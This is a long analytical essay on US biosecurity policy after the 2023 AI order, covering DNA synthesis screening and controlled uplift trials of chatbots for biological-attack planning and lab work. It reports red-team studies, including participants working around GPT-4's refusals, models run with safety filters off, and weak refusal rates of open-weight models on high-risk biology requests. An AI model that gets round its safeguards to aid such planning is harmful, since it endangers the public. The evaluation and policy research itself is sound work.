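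Self-attestation was partly a product of haste, and it is the best evidence against hurrying. Biden's order set a 180-day deadline for the framework. It also asked NIST for technical specifications and Homeland Security for ways to stress-test the system, but Epstein and colleagues found that neither agency had delivered them when Trump revoked the order. The rule was therefore ready before anyone could check compliance with it. Officials also had to narrow the framework in September 2024, five months after publishing it, because specialists objected that it flagged harmless sequences along with dangerous ones. More time spent on the mechanics of screening might have fixed these problems, but more evidence about chatbots would not have.

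But that work was not wasted. NIST kept developing its benchmarks and was still updating the programme's public page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, in August 2026. Mehta and Hopkins consider the methods mature enough to support wider requirements. The November policy relies heavily on NIST, which Biden's order had assigned to the same problem three years earlier.

Another measure issued in the same month of 2023 took longer to develop. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* records that the health department asked for public comments in 2020, published a draft in April 2022, took comments again, and issued its revised screening guidance on 13 October 2023. Nobody revoked the guidance, and the 2026 policy will supersede the relevant parts only when it is fully in force. The slower measure therefore outlasted the fast one. But it could survive easily because it was voluntary,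 which gave opponents little reason to attack it.

Given what officials knew in October 2023, hurrying the screening rule looks sensible. They had a ready-made solution, the cost was low, and there was a real chance they would lose power. In hindsight, the practical gain was small. Four years will pass between Biden's signature and the date when a purchasing condition applies in full.

### The window opened again

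Later events have weakened the argument that it was "now or never". On 29 January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the United States to screen its orders and customers, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. By one estimate, roughly a quarter of American customers have none, so the bill would close the largest gap in the approach that ties screening to federal funding.

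The AI companies joined in that summer. An open letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates to the evening of 3 June, asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. According to FAI, the signatories included the heads of four leading AI companies, Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA companies. Such a law would put the direct costs on DNA sellers rather than AI developers, so the AI executives gave up little by signing. The DNA companies' signatures are stronger evidence of support, although established firms that already screen would also like their cheaper competitors to be required to do so.

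The letter appeared four months after the laboratory trial's null result. Its signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers protecting the public would "meaningfully erode" as AI improved, but they did not claim that chatbots had already made attacks easier. Esvelt's group and Amodei were making the same argument in 2023. Three years later it attracted a far broader coalition, still without a positive wet-lab trial behind it. The models' general ability had visibly grown in between.

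This suggests that an official who waited in 2023 would have had another chance. But no one could have predicted then when it would come or which coalition would support it, and this second window has not yet produced a law. When NTI wrote on 12 November 2026, the Senate bill and its House companion, H.R. 10197, were still pending, and NTI was urging Congress to pass a combined version early in the session that begins in January 2027. The November policy is an executive measure like Biden's, so a later president can rewrite it, and NIST's duties under it depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money is assured. Advocates nearly always believe their window is closing, and are sometimes right; Mehta and Hopkins, writing in October 2026, warn that this one is narrow and may not stay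 open.

Technology may give a better reason for haste than politics does. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and has campaigned for screening, welcomed the November policy as a big step. Yet Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that advances in AI and DNA assembly already require changes to current methods, and that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped. If screening becomes less effective as technology improves, a delay from 2025 to 2027 loses some of the years when it would work best, even if a second political window opens later.

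### Would screening have come anyway?

The voluntary guidance on gene synthesis screening would have come without Biden's AI order. The health department published it 17 days before he signed the order, after a review that officials first attempted in 2018 and restarted in 2020, both during Trump's first term. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes momentum towards firm requirements that had been building for more than a decade before Trump accelerated it.

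His second administration also had its own reasons to take up the subject. It has embraced the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and its May 2025 order dealt with risky biological research in general. In July 2026 it issued a policy on high-risk life science. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy's principles were to bar some research outright, make the whole field monitor its risks, and hold people accountable for reporting them. An administration with those priorities might well have taken up DNA screening without concerns about chatbots or Biden's example.

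The funding condition is a harder case. The advisory board recommended it in 2006, but the officials who took up its report preferred voluntary guidance, partly because guidance would be easier to update. The Venter Institute made the case for the condition again in 2015, but no president acted. After seventeen years of good advice without result, the AI order produced the measure on paper in six months. Trump's May 2025 order plainly drew on that framework, and Cotton and Klobuchar wrote their bill to fit Trump's order.

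That does not prove that each caused the next. If the 2024 framework had never existed, Trump's officials might have started from the health department's guidance and adopted much the same policy. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 and the European Commission proposed a binding law in December 2025, but Mehta and Hopkins attribute the spread of such policies partly to informal contacts among officials, so neither shows what would have happened without the American example.

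Some federal purchasing rule would probably have come by the late 2020s even without the 2023 order, given how widely worry about AI had spread by 2026. The published documents don't show whether it would have come later or been weaker. The drafting records of the May 2025 order might help answer this by showing whether its drafters included screening because they cared about it or because they had inherited a framework and had to decide what to do with it.

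## What controlled studies found afterwards

The first controlled results came out in January 2024, less than three months after Biden signed the order. RAND and OpenAI each compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and both tested planning on paper. A large wet-lab trial followed two years later. These results came too late to inform the October 2023 decision, but they are the best evidence on whether the danger was real.

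### Twelve teams at RAND

Mouton and colleagues put researchers into teams of three and asked each team to plan a biological attack. The main comparison involved 12 teams across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models in their summer 2023 versions. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and for operational feasibility. A plan's viability score was the square root of the product of these two scores, which penalises plans that are strong on one measure and very weak on the other.

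Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 points had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

The researchers did not print a confidence interval, but readers can work one out. They reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.22 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.45. With 12 teams, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction (assuming ten degrees of freedom, a figure the researchers did not state):

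−0.22 ± 2.2 × 0.45 = roughly −1.2 to +0.8

Recalculating from the 12 published team scores gives nearly the same range. The data are therefore consistent with the model making plans much worse or improving them by 0.8 points, nearly a quarter of the internet-only average. The researchers estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point. The study is decent evidence against a large benefit, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

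Their main conclusion, that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities, is harder to assess. No plan from either group reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale, so the task was also beyond the people with only a search engine. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users mostly went back to Google. The study therefore provides little evidence about a model whose safeguards someone has removed, the case that worried Gopal and colleagues. The report acknowledges that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

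RAND also ran three extra teams on one scenario, all with access to a model. Two of them had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was highly experienced with language models and got the best score, 5.24. But its chat records suggest that it succeeded by reading the academic literature carefully, and its plan did not go through the formal judging session, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Team composition seems to have mattered more than access to a model. With so few teams, differences between them could easily hide a real effect of model access.

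Senators had heard a different result a month earlier. Casagrande, whose firm helped run the study, told them on 6 December 2023 that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than the others, though not the scientific side. He warned that the finding was preliminary because there were few teams. In the final report, the operational advantage was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Users of one model had a larger advantage, 0.88 points, but this was not significant either (p = 0.14), and they scored lower on biology than the internet-only teams. Neither document explains the change. Casagrande may have had scores from before the judges discussed the plans, or he may have been using "significantly" in its everyday sense.

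### OpenAI's hundred participants

Casagrande also co-wrote the second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It had 100 participants: 50 with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks covering different stages of making a biological weapon. Graders scored each answer out of 10 without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4.

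GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It also raised completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. It saved neither group any time. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

That last statement depends on the threshold OpenAI chose for significance. Running many tests makes a false positive more likely, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For instance, five measures, five tasks and two groups of people would make 50 tests and lower the threshold to 0.1%. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy, which would not have needed the correction.

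The correction makes sense for someone searching through dozens of comparisons for anything unusual. But the main question was surely whether GPT-4 makes people's answers more accurate, and a researcher who had named that in advance as the only test could have published the same data as a positive result. Choosing that test afterwards because it came out well would overstate the evidence. OpenAI itself noted that standard methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in this field a false negative could do much more harm. Rudner and Douglas made that point about science in general. The result is best read as a small gain that may well be real, though OpenAI did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

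The experts' larger gain is hard to interpret because they used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The gap between the groups could come from expertise, the missing refusals, or both. The completeness scores also have a problem, because language models tend to give exhaustive answers, whereas someone using a search engine may find a detail and not record it.

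### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Neither study could answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that the real obstacle is hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues' trial at Active Site, a non-profit, came much closer. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The chatbot group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. All participants got a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group. They then had a list of objectives and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

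The completion rates for the core tasks were 5.2% with chatbots and 6.6% without (p = 0.759), but most of the other results slightly favored the chatbot group. That group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. On the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet-only group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The gap was wider among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025).

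The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps are not independent. The same people attempt successive steps within a task, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead.

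The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They had not planned this analysis, but added it because so few people finished the core tasks that the planned comparison had little chance of detecting a real effect. They had designed the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

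Those figures affect how far the result should move anyone. In the earlier example, a null result from a trial that would detect substantial help 80% of the time lowered the imaginary official's confidence from 20% to 5%. If "substantial" means doubling the odds of success, the calculation for Active Site's trial is

(0.20 × 0.64) ÷ (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 14%

If it means tripling the odds, the answer is about 7%. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect in mid-2025, but it is easily compatible with a modest one.

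The participants' behaviour gives some idea of why the chatbots did not help more. In the DNA assembly task, the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials. People with chatbots made their first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be correct. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to think less of them, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than light users. Perhaps novices could not recognise bad answers or did not know how to get good ones. If the second explanation is right, the trial understates what a more practised user could do.

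The results also suggest that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier, at least for some tasks, than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection implies. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet for guidance. They struggled more with assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right materials. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and its stock, simplified some of the work, and let people attempt the stages separately, so nobody had to carry out the whole project alone and in secret.

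### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. While the trial was still producing results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core tasks. They reported the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

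| | Internet only | With chatbots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, but they also expected the smallest relative advantage from chatbots, judging by the rough ratio of medians in the last column. They seem to have overestimated novices more than they overestimated AI. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between them are noisy.

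The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after learning the result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their answer, and nine raised it.

The earlier break-even example assumed a loss of $1 trillion and gave thresholds of 1 in 2,000 a year for the screening rule and 1 in 10 for the broad restriction on open-weight models. The forecasters lowered their estimate from about 1 in 330 to 1 in 500, and both figures lie between those thresholds. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which chatbots made novices five times as successful, the median rose only to 0.7%, or about 1 in 140. The comparison is rough, because the forecasts also cover laboratory accidents,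 which DNA screening would do little to prevent. Still, on these estimates, neither the largest laboratory trial so far nor a trial with an alarming result would have changed either decision.

### Novices at a computer

The evidence for uplift is much stronger on computer-based problems. Zhang's team at Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio gave 57 novices ample time to work on difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight sets. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between language models and the internet alone, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked under one condition.

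Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with the models. The study's main figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, while the ratio of the two success rates is about 3.4. The effect is big by either measure, and the 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 excludes a small one. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores.

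The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. Some of the novices also had experience of testing language models. In most of the tests, the best model alone outscored the novices using models. A high score could therefore mean that a novice had copied a good answer without understanding it, which would be of limited use if something unexpected went wrong in the laboratory.

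The exception was a long virology exercise, on which the internet-only novices averaged 58.2% and the novices with models 53.4%, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given participants the central scientific paper on the subject, and suspect that this removed the models' advantage because nobody had to find the right source. If so, much of the chatbots' help on the other tasks was a substitute for knowing what to read. The exercise had other faults, including an instruction that the researchers accidentally left out, so this is only a clue. But 1a3orn had asked whether the same help was available elsewhere, and this result suggests that it often wasn't for novices who didn't know where to look.

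### Models against virologists

Tests of the models alone progressed faster than studies involving people. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by one of the researchers behind the wet-lab trial (METR, 2026). The questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, so they come closer to testing practical knowledge than a textbook quiz does.

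Since then the ability has spread to models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own. On the text-only part of a virology test, the best model scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, even the weakest model scored 48.3%, above the 31% that marks better-than-typical expert performance. The experts' scores look low partly because the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers.

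AI agents, models that can use software and carry out a series of steps, have also outperformed specialists at some computer-based work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on three tasks that required both biology and programming. Every agent did better than the median expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, one model's instructions to a robot produced the intended DNA. A robot that follows a model's instructions requires less skill from its operator, so the tests with human novices may miss this route. However, few would-be terrorists own such a robot, and the checks covered a small part of what a weapon would require.

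### The 2025 safeguards

AI companies acted before the laboratory trial finished. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Zhang's team reports that the company's own trials, in which novices planned how they would acquire a biological weapon, contributed to the decision.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes a table of uplift studies, which gives Anthropic's results as an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. The table lists the analysis as descriptive, so the ratios were not tested for significance. It also includes two wet-lab trials from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift, and the other, with ten, found a trend in favour of AI. OpenAI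 took a similar step to Anthropic's in July 2025, when it decided as a precaution to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology.

A company that adopts a safeguard has judged that the risk is high enough to justify it. That is a much weaker claim than that the harm is now possible, so these decisions do not confirm Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast. Novices with Opus 4 produced better plans, but when Hong and colleagues gave novices Opus 4 and several rivals in a real laboratory that summer, the models did not help more of them finish the core tasks. The decisions also look easy to defend on Collingridge's terms, since a company can relax the filters on its own servers if they turn out to be unnecessary.

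### Trials with later models

The wet-lab trial tested models that are now more than a year old. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives a good reason to expect more uplift from a repeat, but novices would still have to carry out the models' advice in the lab, and the 2025 trial shows how much of the benefit of better answers can be lost at that step. Although forecasters had just seen models overtake virologists, the median forecaster, after learning the trial's result, expected only 7% of novices with chatbots to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising slowly to 11% in 2030.

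Reflection AI ran a trial with late-2026 models as part of its safety testing for Beam. Twenty people without scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. An expert marked the plans and gave zero to nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

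Like the MIT class three years earlier, the trial had no internet-only group. The omission matters less here because uplift can't be larger than the success rate with the model. If nearly everyone with a model fails, uplift must be small for most people, whatever a control group would have done. But one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the whole group's points. That person may have been unusually able, or the model may have helped one novice in ten a great deal. Ten people are too few to tell, and someone worried about terrorism would want to know about rare successes.

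Reflection AI was mainly asking whether Beam would add to the risk from models that people could already download. That is a sensible question when deciding whether to release one more model, but it can miss growth in the total risk, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases could each add an immaterial amount of risk and together add a lot.

### How the 2023 forecast turned out

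Amodei's forecast pointed to the period from July 2025 to July 2026. It had several parts, and they have fared differently.

| What had to happen | Best evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models match specialists' knowledge | o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions | Happened by early 2025 |
| Untrained people can get at that knowledge | Zhang's novices went from about 5% to 17% accuracy | Largely happened on computer-based tasks |
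| Untrained people can then do laboratory work that they otherwise couldn't | Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the core tasks | Not shown by August 2025 |
| Someone can get through every stage of an attack | No trial has tested this | Not measured |

The forecast was most accurate about the models' own answers, which were the easiest part to extrapolate. Its record on the next part is good but less complete, because even a hard quiz covers only some of what a person would need. The laboratory trial took place at the very beginning of the forecast period and ended 11 months before the deadline, so it cannot show what happened later or refute the forecast.

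The forecast also depended on companies failing to adopt appropriate safeguards, and in 2025 Amodei's company adopted stricter ones. Safeguards on open-weight models have mostly stayed weak. Reflection AI put nearly 400 high-risk biological requests to 13 models. Ten refused no more than 36% of them, and the highest refusal rate was 77%. Capable models with weak safeguards therefore exist, as the hackathon's organisers feared, but it remains uncertain how much they help.

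The forecast can't be properly scored, because Amodei spoke of a "substantial risk" without giving a number. If he meant 30%, neither outcome would have shown him to be clearly right or wrong. He also did not say what observation would show that a model could fill in all the missing pieces. A more specific prediction, such as that a quarter of novices with a chatbot would complete a named set of laboratory tasks by July 2026, would have been much riskier to make and much more useful to check.

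The RAND teams with a model had done no better on the science than those without one. One explanation Casagrande offered in December 2023 was that the models made too many errors to support a scientific project with many steps. He predicted that the next year's models would not have this problem unless somebody prevented the improvement. The wet-lab trial suggests that his prediction was too early, since the best models available in the summer of 2025 were still giving novices the wrong materials. Models did improve, however, and by late 2026 they may have overcome the problem.

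### People who already have some skill

Most of this evidence concerns novices, and a null result for novices does not establish one for everyone else. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Among their participants, prior knowledge of biology made no clear difference to how much chatbots helped. However, they could check this only on the cell-growing task, and the range of experience was narrow.

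*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI models than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field may use a model to cover what they never studied. Specialists in the relevant field would mostly save time and get help with troubleshooting. The wet-lab trial fits this account, since its participants were poor at recognising bad advice.

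The opposing argument is that trained biologists need a tutor less. This applies best to specialists and worst to people with only some of the relevant training, such as a biology graduate who has good general technique but has never worked with a virus.

Skilled people can also account for most of the total risk even if a chatbot helps them proportionally less. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding at an attack, and a chatbot doubles it. The expected number of successes rises by 0.001. If ten trained people each have a 1% chance and the chatbot raises it to 1.5%, the expected number rises by 0.05, which is 50 times as much. These numbers are invented, and the comparison could come out the other way if almost no trained person ever wants to attempt an attack. A trial with novices can't show which is the case.

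There is little direct evidence on experts, and it is mixed. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, but they also had a less restricted model. The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts that found no significant uplift from Claude 3. Anthropic has since reported a significant gain from a 2026 model among biologists with doctorates who were planning on paper, though none of their plans was fully workable.

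Laboratory trials with skilled users would be harder to run. There are fewer such people to recruit, and a realistic test would have to challenge them without teaching them something dangerous. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's version of the METR essay, argues that researchers should begin piloting such studies now because they will take so long to get right. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether trials like Active Site's overstate or understate what happens outside them.

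## What acting early cost in credibility

Critics accused the people behind the 2023 warnings of exaggeration, or worse, well before any controlled results came out. Some of these accusations concerned the evidence and others its promoters' motives. The two are worth judging separately, because a researcher's conflicts of interest don't determine whether an experiment is sound or its conclusion is right.

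### Claims that went beyond the methods

The accusation that researchers claimed more in their papers than their methods allowed is the easiest to judge, because the MIT researchers largely conceded it. The methods section of the class exercise paper weakens the claims in its abstract, and a co-author of the hackathon paper agreed that it could not show added risk from current models. The accusation applies less to others, such as Casagrande, who told senators plainly what red-teaming could not establish.

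On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST, which was planning to fund outside research on AI safety. In a press release from Rep. Foushee's office (2023), they complain that findings in the field are "often self-referential" and have not benefited from revision after expert criticism. 1a3orn had found much the same problem in one policy paper by following its footnotes.

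The lawmakers chose an odd example, however. In a footnote, they cited a RAND report on AI and biological risk as research that had not gone through academic peer review, according to *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). RAND answered that the report had passed its usual checks, which include peer review. The description of the cited report fits RAND's preliminary account of the study that Mouton and colleagues finished the next month. If the lawmakers meant that account, they were criticising a study that had the control group the MIT exercises lacked.

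### A shared funder

The best-known case about money appeared in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was using a non-profit, the Horizon Institute, to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing at which Amodei testified. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and includes many people who worry about an AI catastrophe.

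Open Philanthropy also provided nearly all of CSET's money. It had given RAND $5.5 million in April and $10 million in May, the second sum for biosecurity. (Open Philanthropy's website lists a $14 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which may include money added later.) In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the bad papers discussed in the post, and accused it of paying for research that would always reach the same result.

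Horizon's director replied that the institute did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or send them to particular offices. But Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

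The research record supports Levine better than it supports 1a3orn. Smith, commenting on 1a3orn's post, pointed to a paper that 1a3orn had not cited. Open Philanthropy had funded the paper, which argued that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. RAND accepted funding from the foundation and then published a null result. CSET called AI's effect on biological risk "still unclear". Gryphon, whose founder took the warning to the White House, worked on three of the four red-teaming studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, including both that reported no significant uplift.

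Money can shape a debate without changing any findings. When a foundation pays people who already worry about a danger, officials hear about it often. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes this point about donors generally. An official who heard the same warning from RAND, CSET and a Senate fellow might have counted three independent opinions, when one foundation had helped all three reach officials. That is a reason to give their agreement less weight, and officials could have done so more easily if the links had been better known. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure" of where the fellows came from.

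### RAND's part in the order

According to a second Politico article, published in December 2023 after Biden had signed the order, RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4, which contains the reporting duty and the DNA provisions. Senator Ted Cruz relied on this article in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress the month before it was signed.

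The official was Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. In April 2023 he had also circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico he made that request because the plan was unfinished. Matheny sat on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, a position that gave him no financial interest and that RAND said it had reviewed for conflicts.

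RAND's spokespeople said it had given initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions, and that its funders had no influence on its analysis. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre for biological and emerging threats, told VentureBeat that the December article had a "conspiratorial tone" and that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He said his centre had not worked directly on the order or known about it, although its research might have indirectly influenced parts of it.

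Nevo is right that think tanks routinely help to write policy. The timing was awkward, though, because RAND staff helped draft rules that assumed chatbots might help attackers while RAND was still testing whether they do. An organisation in that position has a reason to hope for an alarming result. RAND published a reassuring one within three months, which was about the best answer it could have given to suspicion about its motives.

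The order also omits the licensing system that Alstott was promoting in April, perhaps because a president could hardly set one up without Congress. The overlap with his six recommendations is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than Cruz suggests, at least for DNA screening, because a government advisory board had recommended in 2006 that federal funding be tied to the use of screened DNA.

### What AI companies stood to gain

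Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that run on their own servers, so capable models that anyone can download for free compete with them. Fear of open-weight models could therefore help their business. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the few companies able to meet its requirements. Critics call it regulatory capture when companies steer regulation to their own advantage. Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board.

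Levine argued that the rules would impose costs only on companies building the most powerful models, and that smaller developers would escape them. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved a stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

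If the companies were attempting regulatory capture, they got little from the order. Biden didn't restrict open-weight models, and the review he commissioned recommended only monitoring them. The reporting duty applied above a threshold of computing power that few companies besides the leading ones could afford to reach. The companies may still have tried, and a model developer's private tests deserve more suspicion than a disinterested laboratory's. But Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that it would be wrong to attribute the push to secure model weights purely to "cynical business calculations", and he seems right.

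Several prominent sceptics had commercial interests too. Yoav Shoham, who complained in the same article of "less grounded fear-mongering" among effective altruists, co-founded a rival of OpenAI and Anthropic. Peppin and colleagues include employees of two more rivals, Cohere and Mistral, and Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. Their criticism of the class exercise is still correct, and anyone can confirm it by reading the exercise's methods. Nobody outside Anthropic could check its 2023 results like this, so the company's motives mattered more.

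### Laboratory skill

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* sets out Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection about hands-on skill at length. Since the 1980s, she writes, people have predicted that one new technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons. She thinks these predictions fail because written instructions omit much of what their authors know. In her main example, a Soviet institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant still took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years.

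Some tacit knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. On this view, a chatbot only adds more written instructions, and a novice cannot tell which of them are wrong. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports that last point. Chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and the novices who used them were no better at asking for the right ones.

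Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can manage difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Semafor that hands-on knowledge matters especially in biology because the raw material is so fragile.

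Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that he and his colleagues were shocked when OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on questions designed to test practical experience. He suggested that people may call such knowledge tacit because they need years of practice to connect so many scattered facts and keep them in mind. A model can do this without the practice, so some of what looked like skill may be information. People would still have to learn any manual skills the work requires.

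It is unclear how far the Soviet case applies to a lone attacker or a small group. States wanted weapons they could mass-produce and store. A small group might not need to do either, but it also couldn't call on an institute of specialists.

Only some people in 2023 ignored all this. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the obstacles that biosecurity scholars described to her. The MIT papers did mention them, but these qualifications mostly disappeared as the findings spread. By January 2026 the point had become fairly standard. Experts at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) listed tacit knowledge among the reasons it is so hard to test what models can do in biology.

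Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames similar exaggeration for several costly and ineffective biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and she does not want regulation to be governments' first response to a new technology. She prefers export controls and inspections, which interrupt a secret programme by making its materials harder to assemble and its work harder to hide. DNA synthesis screening works somewhat similarly, so her argument counts more against restricting chatbots than against checking DNA orders.

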